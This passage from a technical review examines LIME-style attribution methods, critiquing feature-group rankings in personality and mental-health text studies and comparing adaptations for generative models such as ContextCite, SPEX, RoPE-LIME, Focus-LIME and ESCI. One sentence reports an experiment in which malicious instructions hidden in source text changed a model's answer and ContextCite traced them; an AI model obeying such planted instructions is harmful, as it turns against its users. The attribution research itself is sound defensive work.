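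The correction can reverse a comparison. Emotion scores higher for the MBTI preference for intuition or sensing (21.32) than for Openness (18.49), but its average weight per text is lower (0.05 versus 0.14).

The high accuracy on intuition or sensing is also misleading. In the public dataset, 7,478 of the 8,675 users report an intuitive type, so a program that always answered "intuitive" would be right 86.2% of the time, the same as the network. The network's probabilities may contain information that accuracy doesn't capture, but the table doesn't show that any feature group helped it predict this preference.

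The thinking-or-feeling row is the best supported. The network reached 74% accuracy, and about 54% of users report a feeling type. The emotion group has 60% of the summed weight in this row, its largest share for any MBTI preference.

#### The missing detail in the kernel

Kerz and colleagues used an exponential kernel with Hamming distance D and a width σ of 0.75√d, where d is the number of groups, so the width is 1.5 for four groups. Some software computes Hamming distance as the number of positions where two masks differ, and some as the fraction. They don't specify which they used, and the two give very different proximity weights under the formula exp(−D²/σ²).

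| Groups removed | Weight if D is a number | Weight if D is a fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.64 |

Suppose each of the 16 possible masks appears once. If D is the number of groups removed, the four masks that remove a single group have 55% of the total weight, and the five that remove three or four groups have less than 2%. The regression then mostly measures how the prediction changes when each group alone is removed from the full text. If D is the fraction of groups removed, those five masks have 27% of the weight, and the regression is closer to averaging each group's effect over all combinations of the other groups.

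The official LIME package also halves the exponent, which would raise the four weights in the middle column to 0.80, 0.41, 0.14 and 0.03. These weights can affect the results because the explained model is a neural network with many interactions, so the groups' effects don't simply add up. The emotion group leads by enough that it would probably still rank first with a different kernel. The order of sentence structure (8.11) and readability (7.06) for Neuroticism is less certain.

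### Six mental-health conditions

Zanwar and colleagues applied the same procedure to Reddit posts later in 2022 and got nearly the opposite ranking. They sampled about 3,500 control posts and about 1,850 posts for each condition except post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), which had 1,600. No diagnosed user contributed more than one post. The posts for the five diagnosed conditions came from a collection whose creators had removed posts containing mental-health terms. The stress posts came from Dreaddit, which has no such filter.

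The 436 features are nearly the same as in the personality study, but the researchers grouped them differently. They split the 77 vocabulary features into 52 measures of lexical richness and 25 measures of how common a post's word sequences (n-grams) are in registers such as fiction or news. They split the lexicon features into four groups: LIWC, the General Inquirer, GALC, and a general emotion and sentiment group made up of the remaining lexicons. LIWC and the General Inquirer sort words into psychological and semantic categories, while GALC lists words for specific emotions.

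The table gives each group's percentage of the summed importance scores. The last row gives the F1 score of the study's features-only network for each condition.

| Group (number of features) | Depression | Anxiety | ADHD | Bipolar | PTSD | Stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readability (14) | 37.06 | 38.83 | 34.68 | 40.10 | 41.86 | 25.14 |
| N-gram frequency (25) | 21.85 | 21.11 | 24.02 | 20.56 | 20.00 | 21.43 |
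| Lexical richness (52) | 15.92 | 15.17 | 15.48 | 14.73 | 14.27 | 26.15 |
| Emotion and sentiment (39) | 12.09 | 11.98 | 11.79 | 11.87 | 11.46 | 12.18 |
| Sentence structure (19) | 8.01 | 7.94 | 8.69 | 7.81 | 7.70 | 9.47 |
| LIWC (61) | 2.48 | 2.42 | 2.61 | 2.41 | 2.29 | 2.71 |
| General Inquirer (188) | 1.98 | 1.94 | 2.08 | 1.91 | 1.84 | 2.22 |
| GALC (38) | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
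| F1 of features-only network | 19.4 | 15.8 | 14.6 | 9.6 | 4.0 | 51.8 |

Readability ranks first for the five diagnosed conditions, and lexical richness narrowly leads for stress. The LIWC, General Inquirer and GALC lexicons rank last in every case, even though they contain 287 of the 436 features. Squaring the scores widens the gaps. For depression, readability then has 59% of the summed weight, while the three lexicons together have less than 0.5%. Zanwar and colleagues conclude that research on mental health in text should rely less on lexicons and more on general text features.

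#### Which model the ranking explains

Zanwar and colleagues don't say which model they used for the ranking. It could be the features-only network or the hybrid with RoBERTa, since both take the feature groups as input. The features-only network is more likely, because the description of the procedure closely follows the personality study, where Kerz and colleagues explicitly chose a features-only model.

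If so, the explained model barely worked for most of the conditions. It chose among seven classes and averaged an F1 of 22.2%, compared with 29.8% for the hybrid and 31.4% for the study's best model, which combined the predictions of the other four. Zanwar and colleagues put chance performance at 12.5%, and the features-only network scored below that for both bipolar disorder and PTSD, the two conditions where readability has its highest shares. The hybrid beat chance on PTSD, with an F1 of 14.0%, but not on bipolar disorder, with 11.8%.

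The PTSD ranking therefore shows which inputs affect the network's PTSD output. That output is almost useless for finding people with PTSD, so the ranking provides very little evidence that readability is a sign of the disorder.

The top three groups have the same order for all five diagnosed conditions, which Zanwar and colleagues find noteworthy. This agreement is also weaker evidence than it appears, because a single network produces all the outputs from shared internal layers, so zeroing the readability features disturbs every output at once. The emotion group's share stays between 11.4% and 12.2% for all six conditions, which seems too uniform to reflect six different ways of writing. Stress differs most from the others, but its posts come from a different collection, which could explain the difference.

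An easier task would have produced a more accurate model to explain. *The Best of Both Worlds* (Zanwar, Wiechmann and colleagues, 2022) trained a separate binary classifier for each condition on posts from the same collections. Its features-only networks reached F1 scores from 58.2% for ADHD to 70.2% for stress, with 65.2% for PTSD. The paper compared feature values directly instead of ranking groups with SP-LIME, and found that 337 of 435 features differed significantly among the conditions and the control group. Stressful posts had much higher proportions of negative words and words about sadness, fear and anger, so emotion words evidently distinguish them from other posts, however the multiclass network used those words.

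#### Regrouping and rescaling

The different groupings probably don't explain why emotion leads for personality and readability leads for mental health. If the groups' effects roughly add up, a merged group's summed weight can't exceed the total of its parts. For depression, merging all the lexicons would give a group with at most 7% of the total weight, and merging lexical richness with n-gram frequency would give one with at most 31%, so readability would still lead with 59%. Only strong interactions within the merged groups could put another group ahead.

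The scale of the features more plausibly explains the mental-health ranking. Neither study reports whether the network received standardised features. Kerz and colleagues mention standardised values only for their figures, and *The Best of Both Worlds* mentions them only for its statistical comparisons. If the network received raw values, zeroing the readability indices would change the input drastically, while zeroing GALC would barely change it, since most sentences contain no words from a given emotion category. This would produce roughly the ranking in the table.

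The personality study is evidence against this explanation, because it used the same zeros and the same 14 readability features, yet readability came third or fourth for eight of the nine traits and preferences. The two studies may have prepared their inputs differently, or their networks may have learned to use the features differently. Repeating both analyses with dataset averages in place of zeros would help to test the explanation. If readability then fell sharply in the mental-health ranking, the use of zeros would explain much of its lead.

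### Readability moves from first to last

*Toward explainable AI (XAI) for mental health detection based on language behavior* (2023) studied five of the six conditions again, all but PTSD, and trained a yes-or-no classifier for each. It used 498 features and ranked them in two separate analyses, one covering 192 general features in five groups and the other covering 306 features from seven lexicons. The general groups include cohesion, which measures how repeated words and connectives link sentences.

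The next table shows the results for the general features. "Style" is the article's name for n-gram frequency. The scores for each condition add up to 100%, and the last row again gives the F1 score of the explained model.

| Group | ADHD | Anxiety | Bipolar | Depression | Stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | 19.66 | 22.26 | 19.90 | 24.13 | 23.25 |
| Lexical richness | 20.51 | 21.08 | 22.97 | 20.60 | 13.12 |
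| Sentence structure | 19.40 | 21.98 | 18.86 | 22.97 | 16.92 |
| Style | 21.30 | 20.42 | 19.50 | 22.09 | 31.76 |
| Readability | 19.13 | 14.27 | 18.78 | 10.21 | 14.96 |
| F1 of explained model | 57.1 | 62.9 | 64.2 | 62.6 | 62.1 |

Readability comes last for ADHD, anxiety, bipolar disorder and depression, the same four diagnosed conditions for which it came first in 2022. For stress it comes fourth of five. Its position means little for ADHD, where the five groups are almost tied, or for bipolar disorder, where only 0.08 percentage points separate it from sentence structure. But its scores for anxiety and depression are clearly low, which contradicts the earlier result.

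The order of the lexicons also changed. In 2022, LIWC scored highest, followed by the General Inquirer and then GALC. In 2023, this order was reversed for the four diagnosed conditions. GALC's share rose from less than 1% to between 13% and 17%, partly because the total no longer included readability and the other general features.

The task, the network and the grouping all changed between the studies, so the cause of the reversal is unclear. The 2023 models performed better, which makes their rankings somewhat more credible. But if readability were a strong and general sign of anxiety or depression, it should not have dropped to last place when the same team analysed posts from the same collections.

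According to the 2023 article, ANEW, ANEW-Emo, SenticNet and EmoLex ranked well because they rate words on continuous scales, while LIWC and the General Inquirer only count them. But the article describes EmoLex as lists of words that evoke particular emotions, and GALC, another set of word lists, outranks the General Inquirer for every condition. Masking with zeros might also favor continuous ratings, because a sentence's average rating is rarely zero. The article notes that lexicon features tend to be sparse, with mostly zero values, but leaves the details of the masking to a supplement.

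The article reports a total of 98.28 over the five conditions for both lexical richness and readability. That total is correct for lexical richness, but the table's values for readability add up to 77.35. For ADHD, the article also ranks sentence structure third and cohesion fourth, although cohesion has the higher score.

### Importance scores and retraining

All four studies call their SP-LIME analysis an ablation. In machine learning, the word usually means removing part of a model or its input, retraining without it, and measuring how much worse the model performs. The 2023 article's conclusion refers to training the models with each feature group left out, but its methods section and tables describe SP-LIME, which does not change the trained model.

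The difference matters because LIME never uses the correct labels. Suppose a classifier raises the stress probability of posts with long sentences, although sentence length has nothing to do with stress. The sentence-structure group would get a high importance score because its values change the output, but a model retrained without it would be at least as accurate. A model may also rely heavily on a group that a retrained model could do without, as with the near-copies described earlier. Only a loss of accuracy after retraining would show that a group adds something the other features can't replace.

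#### Lexicons against general features

The 2023 article includes a retraining comparison, though not in its ablation section. It compares networks trained on the general features, on the lexicon features and on both. The table gives their F1 scores.

| Condition | General features | Lexicon features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADHD | 57.1 | 58.6 | 58.5 |
| Anxiety | 62.9 | 64.8 | 62.5 |
| Bipolar | 64.2 | 63.5 | 61.7 |
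| Depression | 62.6 | 62.2 | 62.9 |
| Stress | 62.1 | 68.9 | 70.8 |

For stress, leaving out the lexicon features lowers performance by 8.7 points, while leaving out the general features lowers it by 1.9. Yet in the 2022 ranking, the four lexicon groups together had 8% of the summed weight for stress. For the other conditions, networks trained on the lexicons alone did about as well as those trained on the general features alone, and for anxiety and bipolar disorder the combination was worse than either. The models and tasks differ from those of 2022, so these results don't prove that the earlier ranking was inaccurate for its own network. But they weaken the recommendation to move beyond lexicons, because that recommendation requires evidence about which features predict a condition, not only about which features change one model's output.

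#### Eye movements during reading

The fourth study reports both importance scores and the benefit of adding the features for the same models, so the two can be compared more directly. In *Measuring the Impact of (Psycho-)Linguistic and Readability Features*, Wiechmann, Qiao and colleagues (2022) predicted eight eye-movement measures for each word, such as how long people look at it and how often they return to it. They combined BERT or GPT-2, an early text-generating model from OpenAI, with 107 features of the preceding sentence, divided into five groups. They trained each combination twice, once with the language model frozen so that only the added layers changed, and once with the whole model trainable.

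The next table shows results on short passages that the models had not seen in training. R², given in percent, measures how well the models predict eye movements. The two columns on the right give the importance scores of two of the feature groups.

| Model | R² without features | R² with features | Gain | Sentence structure | N-gram frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, frozen | 42.2 | 51.7 | 9.5 | 5.69 | 5.44 |
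| BERT, fully trained | 67.6 | 68.6 | 1.0 | 2.48 | 1.44 |
| GPT-2, frozen | 40.2 | 43.7 | 3.5 | 9.06 | 10.10 |
| GPT-2, fully trained | 55.7 | 56.8 | 1.0 | 16.07 | 18.82 |

Frozen BERT gains the most from the features but has modest importance scores. Fully trained GPT-2 has the highest scores but gains only about one point. Its summed weight for n-gram frequency is 12 times that of frozen BERT, yet its average error rose from 5.06 to 5.08 when it received the features. A large importance score can therefore accompany a negligible improvement in prediction. Dataset size can't explain this mismatch between scores and gains, because all four models made predictions for the same texts on the same scale. The gain is for all the features together, so these figures don't test the ranking of groups within a model.

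Wiechmann and colleagues nevertheless use the scores to identify the sources of the improvement. They name sentence structure, lexical richness and n-gram frequency as the three central groups for all the models. This holds for BERT but not for GPT-2, where readability has a higher score than lexical richness in both versions (9.85 against 9.62 when frozen, and 12.68 against 7.02 when fully trained).

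#### Retraining without each group

*Decoding Open-Ended Information Seeking Goals from Eye Movements in Reading* (2025) describes a standard ablation of a model that infers from a reader's eye movements which question the reader wants a passage to answer. The researchers removed one set of features at a time, repeated the full training procedure, including the hyperparameter search, and tested whether performance dropped significantly.

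When the candidate questions concerned different parts of the passage, removing any one of three feature groups significantly reduced performance: the features of individual fixations (the moments when the eye rests on a word), the linguistic features of the text, or the total reading time. Removing the eye-movement measures added up for each word did not significantly reduce it. Those measures summarise the fixations, so a retrained model could probably recover much of the same information from the fixation features. The original model may still have used the word-level measures heavily, and LIME would then have given them a large weight.

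Retraining requires a new round of training for each group, and small differences in accuracy may come from chance variation between runs. Retraining also can't explain a particular prediction or describe a model that is already in use. Researchers have good reason to use LIME to find out what a deployed classifier responds to, but a claim that a group of features helps to detect depression needs the retraining test.

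For some simpler models, neither method is necessary. *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups* (2025) proposes a group score for models that add up a separate function of each feature. In such a model, a group's contribution to a prediction is the sum of its features' contributions, so researchers can compute the score without retraining, define the groups after training, and let them overlap. The networks in the four rankings don't have this structure because they combine features across sentences and groups before producing an output.

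## Adapting LIME to models that generate text

LIME's regression needs a number to predict, but a text generator writes a new text for every altered prompt. Prompts can run to thousands of words, and writing an answer takes more computation than classifying a post. Many commercial models return only text, without probabilities. Most adaptations keep the regression and change the target score, the components or the model that answers the queries.

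### Turning an answer into a target score

Suppose a model receives a document about Anna and answers "Anna was born in Leeds". To find which sentences in the document led to the answer, LIME needs a score for how much of that answer remains when some sentences are removed.

#### The probability of the original answer

One option is to keep the original answer fixed and measure how likely the model would be to write it after reading the altered prompt. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, average the log-probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words):

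S(x) = (1/ℓ) · sum over t of log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x)

Here x is the altered prompt and y₁ to y_ℓ are the tokens of the original answer. The software gives the model the altered prompt followed by the original answer and reads off the probabilities in a single pass, so the model doesn't have to generate any new text. For a one-token answer, such as a class label, the formula gives the log-probability of that token.

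*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) instead multiplies the token probabilities to get the probability p of the whole answer and converts it to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). Log-odds can take any value, so they suit a linear surrogate, which can predict impossible probabilities like the −0.10 in the earlier example. The conversion matters most for short, confident answers. A fall from 0.99 to 0.90 is 2.4 in log-odds, while an equal fall from 0.55 to 0.46 is only 0.36. The probability of a long answer is usually so small that its log-odds and log-probability are almost equal.

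Both scores depend on exact wording. If removing a sentence makes the model more likely to generate "Leeds was her birthplace", the original wording becomes less likely and the sentence gets a large weight, even though the answer still means the same thing.

#### Similarity between the old and new answers

If the model returns only text, it must generate a new answer for each altered prompt. The target score is then S(x) = sim(f(x), y), where f(x) is the new answer, y is the old one, and sim measures their similarity. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested several measures. The simplest computes one embedding for each answer and takes the cosine between the two. BERTScore matches the answers token by token, using embeddings that depend on context. BARTScore is the average log-probability that a separate language model assigns to the old answer given the new one. A fourth measure uses a model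 trained to predict whether one text logically follows from another.

Similarity scores allow for rewording but can barely drop when a fact changes. "Anna was born in Hull" differs from the original by one word, so the two sentences' embeddings may be nearly identical. An entailment model should detect the contradiction, but its mistakes then affect the LIME weights. New answers can also vary randomly between queries, which adds noise.

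#### Divergence between token distributions

A model gives a probability to every token it could write next, not only to the one in the answer. The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares these whole distributions. Averaged over the positions in the old answer, it is

D(x) = (1/ℓ) · sum over t and v of pₜ(v) · log[ pₜ(v) / qₜ(v) ]

where pₜ(v) is the probability of token v at position t under the original prompt, and qₜ(v) is its probability under the altered one. If "Leeds" keeps a probability of 0.6 while most of the rest moves from "York" to "Hull", the log-probability of the answer stays the same but the divergence rises.

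However, the divergence D can't distinguish a sentence that supported the answer from one that worked against it, because D is never negative and removing either sentence raises it. *RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) uses a divergence as its target score, but its formula applies the divergence to negative log-likelihoods instead of distributions, so the exact calculation is unclear.

| Target score | What the explained model must provide | Main weakness |
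|---|---|---|
| Log-probability or log-odds of the old answer | Probabilities of the answer's tokens | Penalises rewording |
| Similarity to a new answer | Text only | May miss changed facts; adds random variation |
| Divergence | Probabilities of all possible tokens | Loses the direction of an effect |

#### How much the choice matters

Monteiro Paes and colleagues used different target scores to rank the parts of the same prompts. The rankings from BERTScore and from a score closely related to BARTScore had an average rank correlation of 0.75 for news summaries by DistilBart, a small summarisation model, and 0.83 for questions answered by Flan-T5-Large. Log-probability, the only score that used the explained model's own probabilities, gave rankings that differed more clearly from the others.

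Monteiro Paes and colleagues then removed the highest-ranked text and measured the effect on the output with three scores. Explanations usually did best when the test used the score they were fitted to, as one would expect. Explanations fitted to log-probability did well on all three test scores, so the researchers recommend using log-probability when it is available. Among the scores that need only the generated text, BERTScore came closest to it.

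In their survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, however, significantly more participants thought the BERTScore explanations reflected how the model had written its summary. The participants could judge only from the highlighted text, so this is evidence that the explanations are plausible. It is not a reason to prefer BERTScore when probabilities are available.

### Splitting long prompts

By default, LIME's text software creates fewer altered texts than a 6,000-word contract has words. For prompts this long, sentences make better components than words, but a user may still want to know which words in a sentence mattered.

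MExGen, the framework of Monteiro Paes and colleagues, works from coarse to fine. It first gives every sentence a weight. It then splits a few high-scoring sentences into phrases or words, leaves the other sentences whole, and computes weights again for this mixture. The user can exclude fixed parts of the prompt, such as the label "Context:", or stop at the sentence level.

For a prompt of 40 sentences with 20 words each, a word-level regression with ten altered prompts per component would need 8,000 queries. Starting with sentences takes 400. Splitting three of them into words leaves 37 sentences and 60 words, which take another 970 queries, for a total of 1,370.

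MExGen's version of LIME, C-LIME, ties the number of altered prompts to the number of components in this way. It also removes only a few components at a time, whereas ordinary LIME removes half of them on average. The altered prompts therefore stay close to the original, and each weight is closer to what the answer would lose without that component. But C-LIME will rarely remove both copies of a fact that appears twice, so both may get low weights. A coarse-to-fine procedure would then select neither for splitting.

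The next table shows the area under the curve as the highest-ranked tokens are removed, up to 20% of the text. Higher values mean the removed tokens mattered more to the target score. Leave-one-out removes one component at a time, L-SHAP estimates Shapley values from neighbouring components, and Partition SHAP is the standard text method in the SHAP software.

| Data and model | C-LIME | Partition SHAP | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out |
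|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM, DistilBart | 14.7 | 10.7 | 14.7 | 14.1 |
| XSUM, Flan-UL2 | 21.3 | 20.0 | 21.2 | 18.4 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, DistilBart | 13.5 | 9.7 | 14.7 | 13.2 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, Flan-UL2 | 31.7 | 30.7 | 30.8 | 28.3 |
| SQuAD, Flan-T5-Large | 61.2 | 59.4 | 59.9 | 59.9 |

Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude that C-LIME consistently outperforms the other methods. The table mostly supports this, although L-SHAP does better in one row and ties in another. Leave-one-out often does nearly as well as C-LIME, which suggests that removing several components at once improves results only a little on these tasks.

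### Sparse regression with few queries

An answer usually depends on only a few sentences of the source text, and ContextCite relies on this. In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues explained an answer about the weather in Antarctica with 32 altered prompts, although the source text had 98 sentences. Ordinary least squares can't determine 98 weights from 32 scores, but the Lasso can find a useful solution if most of the true weights are close to zero.

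The procedure has three steps:

1. Draw masks in which each sentence has an even chance of staying.
2. Calculate the log-odds of the original answer for each altered prompt.
3. Fit a Lasso regression to the masks and scores, and read its coefficients as the sentences' weights.

Unlike LIME, ContextCite does not weight samples by their proximity to the original prompt. Its masks remove half the sentences on average, so a sentence's coefficient describes its average effect across many combinations of the other sentences. If two sentences state the same fact, about a quarter of the masks remove both, so the regression may detect their effect.

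ContextCite can also explain one sentence of a longer answer, using the probability of that sentence given the altered prompt and the original answer up to that point. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish the sources that caused a statement from those that support it. If a model misreads a sentence in the document and makes a false claim, nothing there supports the claim, but ContextCite should still identify the misread sentence.

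The ContextCite experiments used Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets of questions and news summaries. One test removed the highest-ranked sentences and measured the fall in the answer's log-probability. Another removed new random sets of sentences and checked whether the summed weights of the remaining ones predicted the answer's probability. With 32 altered prompts, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention, gradients and semantic similarity. Both tests remove sentences in the same way as the fitting procedure, so they show that the surrogate predicts the effects of deletion, but not that another way of masking sentences would give the same ranking.

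In a more practical test, Cohen-Wang and colleagues changed the model's answer by hiding malicious instructions in the source text. ContextCite ranked these instructions first in more than 95% of cases. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) later applied the same combination of log-odds and Lasso to individual tokens, again because usually only a few sources matter.

### Surrogates with interactions

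A linear surrogate has no terms for interactions between words. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", "never" and "fails" are positive only as a pair, but Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) note in *SPEX* that LIME and Shapley values give each word a positive weight of its own. A regression could include a term for every combination, but with 1,000 components it would need 499,500 terms for pairs and about 166 million for triples.

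SPEX (short for Spectral Explainer) finds the important combinations without listing them all. It writes the target score as a Fourier sum over sets of components:

f(m) = sum over sets T of (−1)^(number of components in T that mask m keeps) · F(T)

Each set contributes F(T) or −F(T), depending on whether the mask keeps an even or odd number of its components. The earlier three-word post, with f = 0.1 + 0.5A + 0.2AB + 0.15C, has only five non-zero coefficients:

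| Set | Coefficient F |
|---|---|
| Empty set | 0.475 |
| "hopeless" | −0.30 |
| "completely" | −0.05 |
| "tonight" | −0.075 |
| "hopeless" and "completely" | 0.05 |

These coefficients reproduce all eight scores exactly. Multiplying the three single-word coefficients by −2 gives 0.6, 0.1 and 0.15, the same weights as in the linear surrogate that counted all masks equally. A user can therefore still rank single components from the Fourier sum, and can also see which pair of components had a joint effect that the linear surrogate split between them.

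SPEX chooses its masks so that each measurement is a sum of many coefficients. If only one coefficient in a sum is large, shifting the masks in a known pattern changes that coefficient's sign in a way that identifies its set of components. The patterns come from error-correcting codes, which are used to recover messages from noisy channels. Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and on two question-answering datasets. For long inputs, its surrogate reproduced the models' outputs up to 20% better than methods that score only single components.

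SPEX was also applied to a trick question that GPT-4o mini answered wrongly 92.1% of the time. The question describes a runaway trolley heading *away* from five people. Shapley values attributed most of the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among four words (both occurrences of "trolley", plus "pulling" and "lever"), which suggests the model was following the familiar version of the puzzle.

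#### ProxySPEX

SPEX still needs about 20,000 queries for 100 components. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced this roughly tenfold by using a regularity in how language models combine inputs. When a large set of components has an important interaction, the smaller sets inside it usually do too. In the paper's two test tasks, more than 80% of the sets formed by removing one component from a top interaction were also top interactions.

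Decision trees are good at learning such nested patterns. ProxySPEX queries the model being explained on random masks, trains a collection of small trees to predict the scores, and calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients. About 200 coefficients matched the accuracy of the full collection of trees. In tests with hundreds of components, ProxySPEX reproduced the outputs about 15% to 25% better than the Lasso.

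Linear surrogates also did well in the comparison when queries were scarce. The Lasso's accuracy improved quickly and then levelled off, and SPEX needed many altered inputs to catch up. Butler and colleagues warn that trees do worse when important interactions don't contain smaller important ones. Both teams also consider interactions harder to interpret than single weights.

SPEX's agreement with human annotators is difficult to interpret. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, SPEX recovered more of the sentences annotators had marked as necessary than other interaction methods did. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that the annotators marked sentences without grouping them, while SPEX returns combinations. The labels therefore can't confirm that a model combined the sentences in the way SPEX describes.

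### RoPE-LIME: a smaller model scores the answer

Picov and Goru query the closed model only once, to get the answer. A smaller open model then scores that fixed answer given each altered prompt. In their experiments, gpt-4o-mini wrote the answers and Qwen-8B scored them. This avoids the cost of repeated queries to the closed model and gives access to probabilities, which the closed model does not provide.

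They also replace LIME's distance between masks with the Relaxed Word Mover's Distance, which matches the parts of one text to the nearest parts of another. They calculate it for each altered prompt, using embeddings with rotary position encoding (RoPE), which represents a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers. The proximity weight keeps the 2016 paper's exponential formula and uses the median distance among the altered prompts as the kernel width. An altered prompt at the median distance therefore gets a weight of 0.37. Removing an informative sentence can now count as a larger change than removing a trivial one, unlike in LIME's standard text kernel.

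After the regression, the method divides the absolute value of each weight by the sum of the absolute values. The scores for each prompt add up to one, but they don't show whether a component made the answer more or less likely.

#### Tests against human labels

The first test used 50 questions from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams. Picov and Goru marked the five most influential words in each question and compared RoPE-LIME with gSMILE, an earlier adaptation of LIME that queries the closed model for every altered prompt. Both used 60 altered prompts. RoPE-LIME's average F1 was 0.508, against 0.368 for gSMILE. Its ROC-AUC was 0.563, against 0.431. RoPE-LIME did clearly better, but its ROC-AUC is still close to the 0.5 expected from a random ranking.

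The second test used the sentences in HotpotQA. It compared how well leave-one-out and Sparse-K, the method's own way of choosing masks, agreed with the annotated evidence.

| Sentences in the prompt | Examples | F1, leave-one-out | F1, Sparse-K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 96 | 0.848 | 0.927 |
| 4–5 | 100 | 0.476 | 0.652 |
| 6–8 | 99 | 0.302 | 0.546 |
| 9–11 | 99 | 0.272 | 0.455 |
| 12 or more | 24 | 0.298 | 0.694 |

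Sparse-K did better in every row, but the table reports its best setting for each row, chosen on the same examples. This selection matters most in the last row, where the second-best setting scored only 0.476.

Sparse-K may also have used more queries. Picov and Goru set the number of altered prompts to c · log K and say the number of queries grows logarithmically with the number of components. But in four of the five best settings, c equals the number of sentences, so the number of queries grows slightly faster than the prompt's length. With natural logarithms, a prompt of 13 sentences would need about 35 queries, compared with 13 for leave-one-out.

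More importantly, neither test checks gpt-4o-mini's behaviour. The results show that Qwen-8B responds to words and sentences that people consider relevant. These results would look the same if gpt-4o-mini had relied on something else.

### Focus-LIME: a smaller model narrows the search

*Focus-LIME* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a smaller model, called the proxy, only to select which part of a document to examine. The method first runs LIME on this proxy to score each paragraph. It keeps the highest-scoring paragraphs, splits them into sentences, and repeats the selection until the remaining text is short enough. The model being explained then scores altered copies of the document in which each word of the selected text has a 50% chance of being kept and all other text is unchanged.

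Restricting LIME to a selected passage gives it more queries per word. With 1,000 altered documents, a 100-word passage gets ten queries per word, while a 6,000-word contract gets only one query for every six words. Liu and colleagues call the problem with the longer text attribution dilution, meaning that the regression has too little data to separate the important words from the noise.

They tested the method on yes-or-no questions about legal contracts (CUAD) and scientific papers (Qasper). They explained answers from GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, using open Qwen models as proxies. The table shows the fall in the probability of the original answer when the top-ranked words are removed, averaged over removals of 1 to 100 words.

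| Method | CUAD, GPT-4o | CUAD, DeepSeek V3 | Qasper, GPT-4o | Qasper, DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME on the whole document | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Explanation from the proxy alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Focus-LIME, no proxy | 0.489 | 0.535 | 0.291 | 0.273 |
| Focus-LIME, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.481 | 0.524 | 0.287 | 0.287 |
| Focus-LIME, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.473 | 0.531 | 0.279 | 0.279 |

The version without a proxy appears to use the explained model itself to narrow the text. One passage of the paper says this version skips the narrowing, but if it did, it should have failed like ordinary LIME. Using a proxy lowered the score by at most 0.016 and saved many queries to the explained model. The small drop is good evidence that the proxies found suitable passages in these two kinds of document.

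In a second experiment, which explained Qwen3-235B's output on film reviews, narrowing improved the same measure by 11.4% on average. The size of the gain is less certain because the researchers compared the original text with whichever narrower selection scored best.

The words Focus-LIME selected also agreed fairly well with lawyers' annotations of the contracts. When the method explained GPT-4o using the larger proxy and returned twice as many words as the lawyers had marked, it recovered 91% of the marked words.

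The proxy can still rule out a paragraph that GPT-4o relies on. The second stage can't correct this mistake, because that paragraph stays in every altered document and never gets a weight. Questions about governing law are an easy test because one clause often settles them. A question whose answer depends on the tone of a whole document would be a harder one.

### ESCI: a trained substitute for repeated queries

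*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* avoids fitting a separate regression for each prompt. Its method, ESCI, collects 20,000 prompts and responses from the model being explained, then trains an energy-based model on them. This model gives each pair of prompt and response a number, called energy, that is lower when the two belong together than when they are mismatched. Some mismatched pairs have only part of the prompt or response swapped, so the energy-based model has to learn which sentences go with which.

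A second network, the interpreter, learns to select the prompt sentences that account for a chosen sentence of the response. Training favors a selection when it has low energy with that sentence and the rest of the prompt has high energy with it. A penalty keeps the selections short. Once trained, the interpreter explains a new response in one pass, without querying the model being explained.

The researchers compared ESCI with a version of LIME that uses only the model's text. This baseline removes sentences from the prompt, has the model generate a new response, and uses BERTScore to measure its similarity to the chosen sentence. It then fits a Lasso with proximity weights like LIME's. With about 15 sentences per prompt, it used up to 1,000 queries for each explanation.

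For the main test, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B wrote short biographies from lists of facts (WikiBio). The researchers measured how well the model preserved the chosen sentence when given only the selected facts, and subtracted how well it did so when given only the other facts. A higher difference is better. Each cell lists the result for Llama, then Gemma.

| Method | Logical entailment | Embedding similarity | Log-likelihood |
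|---|---|---|---|
| ESCI | 0.108 / 0.228 | 0.023 / 0.023 | 0.124 / 0.204 |
| LIME, text only | 0.131 / 0.250 | 0.301 / 0.298 | 0.421 / 0.421 |
| String matching | 0.060 / 0.180 | 0.240 / 0.247 | 0.725 / 0.725 |
| Random selection | −0.244 / −0.283 | −0.107 / −0.152 | −0.180 / −0.130 |

LIME beat ESCI on all three measures for both models. Its lead was small on entailment, which the researchers treat as the most reliable measure. BERTScore is itself based on embeddings, so LIME may have had an advantage on the similarity measure. String matching, which only checks for shared words and numbers, did best on log-likelihood because the biographies mostly repeat the listed facts.

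The number of selected sentences may also affect these results. Longer selections tend to score higher because they give the model more facts, which makes the chosen sentence more likely to survive, and leave fewer facts in the remainder, which makes it less likely to survive there. ESCI's penalty favours short selections, and the random baseline is also sparse. It would be fairer to compare the methods using the same number of sentences for each.

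ESCI's main advantage is that, once trained, it needs no queries to explain a prompt. Training takes 20,000 queries, as many as this version of LIME needs to explain 20 prompts. Judging by the table, LIME is the better choice for a handful of prompts. For thousands of prompts from one application, ESCI could be the only practical option, but users would have to retrain it for each model and type of task.

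### Do the weights describe the proxy?

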